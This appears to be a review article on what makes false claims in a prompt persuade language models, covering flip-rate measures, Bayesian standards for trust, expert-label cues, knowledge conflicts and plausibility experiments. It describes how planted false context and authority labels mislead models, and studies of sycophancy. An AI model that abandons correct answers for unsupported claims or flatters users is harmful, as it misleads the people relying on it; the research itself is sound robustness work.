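# What makes a false claim in context persuasive to a language model

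## What counts as persuading a model, and how much trust would be right?

Large language models answer questions using what they learned from a very large body of text in training and what is in their context. The context is all the text a model receives when it answers, including instructions, the user's messages, documents retrieved by search and the output of software tools. Usually the two sources agree, or the context adds something that training left out. But sometimes the context contains a false claim, and a model that would have answered correctly may then keep its answer or give it up. Researchers want to know what determines whether it does, because people increasingly use models to get information from the web, and web pages, users and tools are all wrong some of the time.

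Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to translate "Leo is taller than Cathy" into predicate logic, where Txy means "x is taller than y", l stands for Leo and c for Cathy. The model correctly chose Tlc. It still chose Tlc when they added a sentence saying that another AI assistant had chosen Tcl. When they replaced the AI assistant with "a subject expert", GPT-5.4 switched to Tcl, which means that Cathy is taller than Leo.

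The expert did not exist. The added sentence was a bare assertion, a statement that an answer is correct, given without reasons or evidence. The prompt that worked differed from the one that failed only in the claim's provenance, meaning who or what it supposedly came from. The question itself contained all the information needed to answer it.

### Where an answer comes from

Training stores knowledge in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) calls this parametric knowledge and distinguishes it from contextual knowledge, which the model reads as it answers. Developers supply context because weights go out of date and retraining is expensive. They usually do this through retrieval, in which a search system fetches documents and places them in the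 context. Retrieval would be useless if documents never changed the model's answers. The model therefore has to be able to revise its prior, meaning the answer it gives before anyone adds the claim and how strongly it favours that answer.

Researchers use the term knowledge conflict when the context disagrees with what the model learned, or when parts of the context disagree with each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls it a context-memory conflict when a document or message contradicts learned knowledge, and an inter-context conflict when, for example, two retrieved documents contradict each other. A third kind, intra-memory conflict, occurs when the learned knowledge is itself inconsistent and the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. This complicates experiments, because some answers will change regardless of what experimenters add to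 the prompt.

Two parts of a context can conflict without either being false. For example, two accurate documents may give different populations for a city because they date from different years. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists misinformation as one of six types of conflict, alongside inference, time, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Seven models fell short on the paper's 5,781 test cases.

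Real contexts contain such conflicts less often than the experiments might suggest. Augenstein's group compared artificial test sets with evidence retrieved by a real search, and found that conflicts were rare in the retrieved evidence. Most experiments in this field plant the false claim deliberately, so they show how a false claim affects a model but very little about how often models encounter one.

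### Counting changed answers

An experiment on persuasion puts each question to the model at least twice, once without the false claim and once with it. The flip rate is the share of initially right answers that the claim turns wrong:

flip rate = (right without the claim, wrong with it) ÷ (right without the claim)

Uptake is narrower. It is how often the model gives the particular wrong answer that the false claim supports.

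Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The experimenter then adds a false cue to each question, naming one wrong option. The model now gets 28 of those 70 questions wrong, choosing the cue's option on 22 and a different wrong option on six. The flip rate is 28/70, or 40%. The targeted flip rate, which counts only changes to the cue's option, is 22/70, or 31%. The other six flips also matter, because a cue can change a model's answer without convincing it of the false claim.

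If 12 of the 30 questions that the model got wrong from the start end on the named option, raw uptake over all 100 questions is 34%. That figure can overstate the cue's effect, because it doesn't show how many of the 12 would have ended there without the cue. Plain accuracy can understate the effect. If the cue moves five of the 30 wrong answers to the right one, accuracy falls from 70% to 47%, a drop of only 23 points even though 28 answers flipped from right to wrong.

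Ravikiran and Vohra's audit shows how large the distortion can be. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and varied only a sentence saying that it had been chosen by a subject expert, by most people who saw the question, by another AI assistant, or by a student who was guessing. The models had to reply with one letter and no written reasoning. Pooled over the four sentences, GPT-5.4 gave the named wrong option in 21.4% of its valid answers. The rate was 10.1% on questions it had first answered correctly.

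We can calculate the rest from the paper's other numbers. Without a cue, GPT-5.4 answered 46.0% of the questions correctly and gave almost no invalid replies, so it must have picked the named option on about 31% of the questions it had first got wrong. Nearly four-fifths of its raw uptake came from those questions.

| Model | Right without a cue | Raw uptake | Uptake among first-right answers | Same, "expert" cue | Same, "most people" cue |
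|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 21.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0% | 20.8% | 14.2% | 37.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.4% | 33.6% | 25.2% | 66.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2% | 47.0% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 20.4% |

Raw uptake even ranks models in the wrong order. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resists slightly better than GPT-5.4, but it does worse when only questions the model first answered correctly are counted. The expert sentence had the largest effect on every model. Pooled across the four models, it produced targeted flips in 41.1% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the "most people" sentence, although both sentences named the same option and, in English, used the same verb.

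The smaller numbers call for caution. A right first answer may have been a lucky guess, so even the conditioned rate does not show that a model abandoned something it knew. The audit included a harmless filler sentence as a control, but Ravikiran and Vohra do not report how often the filler alone changed a right answer to the wrong option in question. Claude's 1.3% for the "another AI assistant" sentence could therefore be noise. The paper also gives no exact counts, and the width of its confidence intervals suggests only a few hundred right first answers per sentence, although 5,000 questions should supply two thousand or more. These problems do not cast doubt on the 28.6-point gap between expert and majority.

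Rates from different studies are not directly comparable either, because researchers choose the wrong answer in different ways. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used the wrong option that another model scored as most plausible rather than a random one, which makes the test harder.

A flip rate is of little use when the context contains two documents that support different answers. The natural measure is then a win rate, which is the share of cases in which the model gives document A's answer, out of those in which it gives either document's answer. A fair test runs each question twice with the answers swapped, so that neither document has the advantage of supporting the more believable answer. Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test on two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in which the user endorsed one wrong answer and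 an outside source endorsed another. When the models changed their answer, they favored the more trustworthy-looking source over the user, often by a large margin. A win rate only compares the two documents, so even a document that always wins can be too weak to change the model's answer on its own.

### Movement that stops short of a new answer

Counts of changed answers miss a good deal. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer and, in most of these tests, outputs the likeliest. If a false claim takes the right answer from 90% down to 55%, the output stays the same. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, built a targeted persuasion score to catch such shifts. Its simplest version is a subtraction:

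score = P(target answer | claim and question) − P(target answer | question)

The score runs from −1, when the claim has moved all the probability away from the target answer, to 1, when it has moved all the probability from other answers onto the target. Some false statements about countries' official languages scored high with the small model Qwen-2.5-7B even though its answer had not followed them. A more elaborate version gives partial credit for near misses, so a film rating of 4 counts as closer to a target of 5 than a rating of 2 does. The score improves on one from Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. That earlier score measures how much a context changes the probabilities across all answers, but it does not show which answer became more likely.

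Subtracting probabilities treats a five-point shift as the same size anywhere on the scale. Many researchers prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Going from 50% to 55% is a shift of 0.20 in log-odds, while going from 95% to 99% is a shift of 1.65, because it takes far more evidence to cut the remaining doubt from 5% to 1% than to move from 50% to 55%.

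The last measure is a belief rating, which a researcher gets by asking. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, had people rate how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then rate it again after learning who had made it. Models can state a probability in the same way. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, use a model's ordinary prose instead of asking directly. Two other models judge what price a speaker who used those words would pay for a bet on the claim. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that if a model initially reports 100%, supporting evidence cannot raise the number. A stated probability also may not match the one the model assigns internally, and a changed answer may not mean a changed belief.

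### How far should a report move a belief?

A model can have a high flip rate and still be updating reasonably, because unlike the experimenter, it doesn't know which answer is true. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support available when the model made it. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer or reach the right one through an unsupported guess.

The usual standard for the right amount of movement is Bayes' rule, in its odds form:

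posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the report

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would make the same report if the claim were false. A source that is equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false has a ratio of 1, so its report is no evidence about the claim.

If a model gives a claim a 5% probability, the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose a source then reports the claim, and this source asserts such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. The probability has risen about sixfold, but the claim is still more likely false than true. The right response to this fairly good source is to become much less sure that the claim is false but keep the same answer. A flip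 rate would show no effect here because it counts only changed answers.

Next, a second website copies the claim from the first. It would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio of the copy is 1 and the belief stays at 32%. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, just as hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four repeat the same story uncritically. If the second report comes instead from a source of equal quality that checked the claim for itself, the odds multiply by 9 again, to 81 to 19, and the belief rises to 81%.

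So far the quality of the source has been fixed in advance, but in practice nobody knows it exactly, and what a source asserts is evidence of its quality. Collins and colleagues describe a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and in effect tosses a coin. If a source has an 80% chance of being reliable, it will assert a true claim 90% of the time (the 80%, plus half of the remaining 20%) and a false one 10% of the time, which gives the ratio of 9 used above. But once it has asserted the claim held at 5%, the chance that it is reliable falls from 80% to 29%, because a source that asserts such an unlikely claim is more likely to be guessing than reporting what it knows. The next thing it asserts, on an unrelated subject, should carry a ratio of only 1.8. If it had instead asserted something already held at 95%, its chance of being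 reliable would have risen to 88%.

A related model by Olsson and Angere allows for sources that are worse than random, like a used-car dealer whose praise for one of two cars is a reason to prefer the other. Collins and colleagues tested these ideas by attributing claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. People gave more weight to reliable sources and lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim.

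*Whom to trust?* (2023) observes that describing someone as an expert can be as misleading as the message the description accompanies. In a model's context, the label and the claim often come from the same source. If an "expert" is quoted as saying that Tcl means "Leo is taller than Cathy", that person probably either isn't an expert in logic or never said it. GPT-5.4 was able to draw that conclusion, and the sensible response was mostly to trust the label less.

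The yardstick also changes how to interpret another part of the audit, which used three more versions of the prompt. In these, the added sentence said the source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma's rate of targeted flips rose with the stated accuracy, from 1.3% to 8.8% to 58.6%. Claude's went from 2.6% to 2.1% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate hardly changed (7.4%, 7.0%, 9.6%), and neither did Qwen's (27.3%, 28.2%, 25.9%).

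Gemma's deference may be reasonable, even though it looks gullible. These models got only 43% to 59% of the questions right unaided, so a model with that record would do better overall by copying a source if the source really is right nine times out of ten. Qwen's flat line is much harder to defend, since it followed a source that is usually wrong as readily as one that is usually right. GPT-5.4's flat line could reflect healthy doubt about an unverified number or insensitivity to it, and the data don't show which. Ravikiran and Vohra decline to call any of these rates too high, because that would require knowing the model's confidence and the source's real competence, and they had neither.

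### How closely models follow the rule

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, against requirements of this kind. Evidence for an answer should raise confidence in it, evidence against should lower it, and irrelevant text should not change it. They gave the models science, trivia and arithmetic questions with either the genuine supporting passage or a replacement. Some replacements contained conflicting sentences instead of the original ones, some contained both, and some came from a different question.

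On the science questions, genuine evidence raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 85% to 94% and its accuracy from 67% to 84%, as it should. Conflicting evidence lowered accuracy to 57%, but confidence fell only to 83%. On arithmetic, where GPT-3.5 got just 8% right unaided, conflicting evidence cut accuracy to 2% and raised confidence from 74% to 93%. Only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly when it was given conflicting passages.

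That test measures the model's confidence in whatever answer it ends up giving, so high confidence after conflicting evidence may mean either that the model ignored the passage or that it fully accepted it. A model that fully accepted a false passage would report high confidence in the false answer, as Bayes' rule says it should if it treated the passage as strong evidence. The fall in accuracy suggests that the model accepted false passages fairly often.

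The result for irrelevant text is worse and easier to interpret, because such text should change neither accuracy nor confidence. A passage from another science question lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 53% and its confidence to 71%. Text from a different subject did less harm. Part of any flip rate may therefore come from distraction, which is a reason to include a control passage that makes no claim about the answer. When conflicting sentences were added to the genuine ones, both models did about as well on the science and trivia questions as with the genuine passage alone. GPT-4o also did about as well on arithmetic, but GPT-3.5's arithmetic accuracy fell from 95% to 78%.

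Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence for the right answer. They compared a reputable authority with an anonymous post, for example, and a highly detailed text with a general one. Models stated higher confidence when given the stronger versions, as the rule requires. But the models that stated their confidence were right less often with the more credible source than with the weaker version, and the same was true of the more detailed text. Evidence from recent findings or controlled experiments raised both confidence and accuracy. When the researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the output words instead of asking for it, stronger evidence did not increase it.

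Both of those models are now old, but Jhang's October 2026 experiment covers 15 configurations of newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model estimated how probable a statement was, then estimated again after reading a sentence that strengthened or weakened it. On average, the estimates moved in the right direction in all 15 configurations, by 16 to 29 percentage points. When the sentence was introduced with "Someone said that" instead of wording that presented it as something learned, the movement shrank in 13 of the 15, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Hearsay has a lower likelihood ratio than established fact, so it should move the estimates less. The data can't show whether the reduction was the right size, because they record only the direction in which each sentence should change the estimate.

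Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found that models were much less sensitive to a source's reliability when they had to judge it themselves. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site gave a different figure. The sites had published reliability ratings. Given two sites, models changed their answers more for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Describing a source as an "expert" or "correct 90% of the time" in the prompt evidently affects models far more than naming a reliable news site.

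Ashkinaze and colleagues propose two further norms. A model should move more when a claim brings it closer to the truth, and it should not move away from a correct answer when it meets a false claim. A sample of 299 American users endorsed both. The norms make sense as goals for a product, but the objection from Shapira and colleagues applies to them as standards of reasoning, because meeting them depends on facts the model had no access to. For example, a model that is 60% confident in a correct answer ought to become less confident when a good source contradicts it.

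One way around the problem is to test a model against its own probability estimates. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model separately for its prior, for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true, and for how likely it would be if the outcome were false. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief those three numbers imply, and measure the model's error as the gap between that belief and the one it states. The method needs no answer key, so it works for moral judgments and forecasts as well as trivia. But it doesn't detect misplaced trust, because a model that rates every stranger's word as strong evidence and updates accordingly shows no error.

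### When going along is right

Atwell and colleagues treat a user's opinion as evidence, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily being sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. To detect it, they test whether the model moves further towards an opinion when it comes from the user than when it comes from an unnamed third party. Botas and colleagues similarly argue that a patient who changes their mind after a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic.

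The task can determine whether a model should go along with a false claim, whatever the evidence. If a model is told to answer only from a passage, the right answer is whatever the passage supports, and a model that repeats the passage's false statement has followed the instruction. The same is true of a prompt that begins "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog", an example from Nguyen and colleagues. They add that a summary of a news article should stick to the article, while a critique of its objectivity may need outside knowledge. A flip rate measured under an instruction to trust the text measures obedience, and some published rates are high for that reason.

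Many ordinary requests take a doubtful claim for granted, and a model that goes along with one is neither clearly obeying nor clearly making an error. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered to the user and compared them with conversations about the same claims. Their score is the slope of the model's expressed belief on the user's, so 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversation and 19 on tasks. All 18 models went along with the user more readily on tasks than in conversation.

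A model can also be too hard to persuade. In the comparison by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus's lower rate doesn't by itself show better judgment, because half of the suggestions were correct, on questions the model had first got wrong. When the prompt described the source of the suggestions as trustworthy, Opus adopted them 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. The goal is selective trust, which means rejecting misleading context, using correct context and ignoring irrelevant context. Tests that use only false claims can't measure this, so benchmarks such as MIST, which has four matched conditions, compare several kinds of context.

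## How much do the model's own knowledge and the claim's plausibility matter?

A false claim's chance of persuading a model depends on how confident the model already is in its own answer and how plausible it finds the false one. These can vary separately. Suppose a model is asked for the year of an event and assigns a probability of 60% to the right year, 1976, 6% to 1965 and 0.06% to 1899. It then reads a document that names a different year, and it treats such a document as 20 times more likely if the named year is right than if 1976 is right. By Bayes' rule, a document naming 1965 makes that year twice as probable as 1976 (6/60 × 20 = 2), so the model should switch. A document naming 1899 leaves 1976 fifty times as probable as 1899, so the model should keep its answer. If the model had started with 95% on 1976 and 3% on 1965, it should have kept its answer after reading either document.

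### Why the early experiments disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made false passages by swapping names. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they took a passage that answers it and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". The model they show still answered "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and sorted its new answers into original, substitute and other. Their main measure leaves out the other answers:

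memorization ratio = original ÷ (original + substitute)

Most of their models were versions of T5, an older Google model, which they trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. One trained on Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. They counted these answers as failures, although the model that answered "Germany" was right.

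Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models. They asked each model a question with no document and had it write out the background to its answer. If the model changed its answer after reading that background, they dropped the question. Then they had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One such passage gives the capital of the Kingdom of France as Néma, cites the French government's website and mentions Néma's royal palace. When given two passages against its answer and none for it, ChatGPT kept the answer on only 3.7% of PopQA questions, which ask for simple facts about people, places and creative works. GPT-4 did so on 8.9%.

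Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarizes the disagreement as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time in the 2021 study and following it about 96% of the time in the 2023 one. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result, but the 47% does not appear in the text or tables of Longpre and colleagues, and an average would hide how much their results varied. The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on questions from its own training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers were not in that set.

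The 96% also isn't the rate at which false passages changed correct answers. ChatGPT's unaided answers to PopQA questions were wrong about as often as they were right, and Xie and colleagues kept the wrong ones in the experiment, so the passage that contradicted the model could be true. They also told the models to answer from the passage, so some of the 96% comes from following that instruction.

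Still, the contrast is real, because Xie and colleagues found both results with the same models. When they swapped names instead of writing new passages, the models mostly kept their answers, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 did so especially often. Their example shows why. After the swap, the passage reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and everything except "London" still points to Washington.

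They conclude that coherence makes the difference. That is plausible, but the fluent passage about Néma is also longer than a swapped name, gives reasons and cites an official source. *Memory vs. Context?* offers a partial check. Replacing a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) made all 31 models tested more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. To test whether length alone could do this, the researchers put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the one-sentence claim and the question. In one small model, Pythia-2.8B, the share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%, but in many models from other families the same filler lowered that share, by as much as 39 percentage points. Length alone therefore can't explain why the coherent passage worked on every model, though the experiment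 doesn't separate the effect of coherence from that of reasons and details.

Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting their own answer and one contradicting it. ChatGPT kept its answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 65% of the time, and GPT-4 kept about 80% of its answers on the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems unfair. If the two passages are equally good, they cancel out, and the model should give its original answer every time. By that standard, GPT-4 relied too little on its own knowledge, and ChatGPT slightly favored the passage that contradicted its answer.

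### Scoring the claim and the question separately

The persuasion score from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* has a companion, susceptibility, which measures how movable the model is on a given question. The persuasion score belongs to a context c and a question q:

persuasion(c, q) = sum over all answers a of P(a | c, q) × ln[P(a | c, q) ÷ P(a | q)]

Here P(a | c, q) is the probability the model gives to answer a after reading the context, and P(a | q) is its probability without that particular context. The score is 0 if the context changes nothing, and its unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Susceptibility belongs to the question alone, and is the average persuasion score over the contexts the model might meet:

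susceptibility(q) = sum over all contexts c of P(c) × persuasion(c, q)

This average is also the mutual information between the context and the answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer.

For a famous fact with two possible answers, a model might give the right answer a probability of 90%, which rises to 99% after a supporting passage and falls to 81% after a contradicting one. The persuasion scores are then 0.07 and 0.04 nats, and if the two passages are equally common, susceptibility is the average score, 0.05 nats. For an obscure fact, the probability might start at 60%, rise to 95% after a supporting passage and fall to 25% after a contradicting one. The scores are then 0.33 and 0.25 nats, and susceptibility is 0.29 nats, more than five times as high as for the famous fact.

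The susceptibility score depends on which contexts the experimenter includes, so a model can seem hard to persuade on a question only because the passages were weak. The persuasion score measures how much a passage changes the model's answer probabilities. A passage that brings a model to 90% on a false answer scores about 3.8 nats if that answer started at 1%, but only 0.8 if it started at 30%, although the model ends up equally wrong.

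### Does firm knowledge protect an answer?

Jeripity Venkata argues that the earlier studies disagreed because they studied different situations. In some, the model is given a document and nothing prompts it to produce its own answer, so the outcome depends on the quality of the document. In others, the model considers its own answer alongside the document, and the outcome depends on how firmly it holds that answer. In the rest, the instructions specify which source to use, and this overrides everything else.

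The test used 450 PopQA questions, mostly about directors, authors and genres. The questions were grouped by whether their subjects were obscure, middling or famous, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often each subject appeared in a model's training data. In the first version, each of five models read one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, and then the question. In the second, the model answered the question first, and the next message contained the false sentence, presented as coming from a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

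| Model | False sentence alone, obscure / famous | After the model has answered, obscure / famous | Told to use its own knowledge, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |

Firm knowledge protected answers in the second version by 21 to 31 points in four of the five models, but the protection was weak. Claude and GPT-5.5 still gave up their answers on seven in ten of the famous questions after one unsupported sentence. These figures include questions that the models had first got wrong, so they are not flip rates. Jeripity Venkata did count those questions separately in another version, where the prompt only reminded the model of its answer ("You said...") before giving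 the false sentence. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98% of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 98% of those it had got wrong. Llama was the only model that clearly did better when it had first been right, adopting the false answer on 57% of those questions and 83% of the others.

The largest effect is in the last column of the table. Changing the instruction took Claude from nearly always adopting the false answer to almost never adopting it, even though the same false sentence was in context. Claude evidently had its own answer available under both instructions.

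The three-way division doesn't fully fit its own data. It predicts that familiarity shouldn't matter when the model sees only a document, but it mattered a good deal for Llama. Familiarity should then matter once the model's own answer is in view, but it hardly did for Gemini, and it didn't for GPT-5.5 when the prompt reminded the model of its answer. Jeripity Venkata concludes from the GPT-5.5 result that the reminder didn't really make the model's knowledge compete with the document. That may be so, but the theory gives no way to tell whether the two are competing except by checking whether the model resists. The version in which the model answered first also told it that a source disagreed, so two things changed at once. And, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, the experiment never varied the coherence of the false text, which is supposed to explain the original disagreement. The division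 is a useful reminder of which experiments are comparable, and the part about instructions has strong support, but the division does not yet predict what a given model will do.

*Memory vs. Context?* tests the familiarity effect on many more models, though smaller ones. The researchers gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", covering 218 countries and 47,299 pairings of a country with a wrong capital. They estimated familiarity from how common each country's name is in written English. Seventeen of the models clearly kept the right capital more often for commonly mentioned countries. Others, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models tested, showed no such effect. These models may have trained on so much text that they learned the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries well. Or the frequency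 of a country's name in written English may be a poor guide to how often it appears in their training data, which is not public.

The same study shows how fragile such measurements are. With the question-and-answer wording above, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time. When the researchers kept the false sentence but replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", for the model to complete, it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time. Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95%. Nobody would conclude from the first wording alone that these models know their capitals, and nobody would guess from the second that they were so easy to mislead. (The models received these prompts as raw text to continue, without the chat format that the post-trained ones normally work in, which may have made them more sensitive to wording.)

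A model may also accept a false claim because it doesn't know the correct answer. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test set, even when they were given no false claim. They accepted nearly all the false authors, but this doesn't show how they would treat a claim that contradicted something they knew.

Augenstein describes DynamicQA, a dataset that separates facts that never change from facts that change over time or that people dispute. False contexts moved models more on the unchanging facts, although one would expect models to be surer of those facts and defend them better. A fact's tendency to change also predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Part of this could come from the measure, a variant of the persuasion score. If a model is confident about a fixed fact, its probabilities must change more before it adopts a false answer, so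 each success scores higher.

Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect using the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Edit counts did not predict resistance, although page views did. This is a weak test because it counts edits to everything about a person or film, while the question concerns one fact that probably never changes, such as who directed a film.

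### How far from the truth can a claim be?

Longpre's group had already tested claims that make no sense. For example, they replaced Saint Peter at the gates of heaven with the United Nations, or a date with a person's name. On questions like those it had trained on, the T5 model returned to the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name or other text replaced a number or date. It accepted the nonsense more often when one kind of name replaced another. On questions with unfamiliar answers, it rarely returned to the original, however nonsensical the replacement.

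In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the effect of plausibility by making small and large changes to correct answers. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. In the documents, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with slight, significant and comical variations. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Six models answered each question with and without the document.

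The further the document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own. The reference answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but adopted the document's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg. The model thus rejected an implausible overdose but failed to distinguish a plausible, dangerous one from the correct dose.

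A model's confidence in its own answer also mattered. Wu and colleagues plotted the probability a model gave its answer before seeing the document against how often it then adopted the document's answer. The slope was negative for all six kinds of question, from −0.1 to −0.45, so a model that was 10 percentage points more confident was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to switch. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete certainty would lower the rate by only 45 points, whereas an ideal reasoner who was completely certain would never switch.

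The models often deferred to false documents. The first three columns below cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, and the last covers the reverse.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the document's wrong answer | Gave another answer | Took the document's right answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
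| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

These models are all long out of date, but the comparison between Claude Opus and GPT-4o is still useful. Opus took half as many wrong answers from documents as GPT-4o did and just as many right ones, so it wasn't simply rejecting whatever the documents said. The flip rates are 67% for GPT-4o and 42% for Opus, which are higher than the figures in the second column because the "other" answers are wrong too.

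The averages also depend on the mix of errors the experimenters chose. Documents with only slightly wrong answers would have misled the models more often, and documents full of absurd answers like "Blob Lawnface" would have misled them less often.

Distance from the recorded answer is an imperfect measure of plausibility, because the recorded answer can itself be wrong. One of the printed examples asks for the Olympic record in men's 10,000-metre speed skating and gives the right answer as 49.45, which, if that is in seconds, means a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. The real record is more than 12 minutes, so the entry has apparently lost its minutes. The document meant to exaggerate the time tenfold gives 8 minutes 10 seconds, which is still too fast for a human but much more plausible than the recorded answer. GPT-4o accepted the document's time. Errors like this should add noise to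 the curves, so the true effect of plausibility may be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

### When the task changes the effect

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether plausibility has the same effect when a model uses the same passage for different tasks. They tested five small open models and GPT-5.2. For questions with more than one defensible answer, they identified the answer each model consistently preferred. The plausible contradiction was a passage supporting another defensible answer, and the implausible one was a passage GPT-4o had rewritten to be absurd. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown out by an impact, a plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

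When instructed to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. As in ClashEval, the model relied more on its own knowledge when the contradiction was less plausible. But even the implausible contradiction lowered the rate by 17 points, although the instruction made the passage irrelevant.

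The large drop needs careful interpretation because the plausible passages came from real documents supporting answers that informed people accept. A model that moved towards one of these answers had failed to follow the instruction, but it was not necessarily accepting a falsehood and may have picked up correct information. The experiment therefore compares good evidence with nonsense, and shows less about false claims that sound right.

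When the instructions told models to answer only from the passage, they should have given its answer even when it contradicted their own knowledge, whether it was plausible or not. All six did worse with contradicting passages than with passages that matched their knowledge, and GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse with the implausible ones because it rejected their claims. As a group, though, the models showed no clear preference for plausible contradictions over absurd ones. When they only had to copy out a sentence that answered the question, conflict hardly mattered. Some did slightly better with the absurd passage, perhaps because its key sentence was easier to spot.

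In another task, models received two contradictory passages and had to report both answers. All six models scored 2 to 13 points higher when the passage that contradicted them was absurd. Sun and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because one might expect a model to leave out an absurd answer. Perhaps absurdity makes a disagreement easier to detect.

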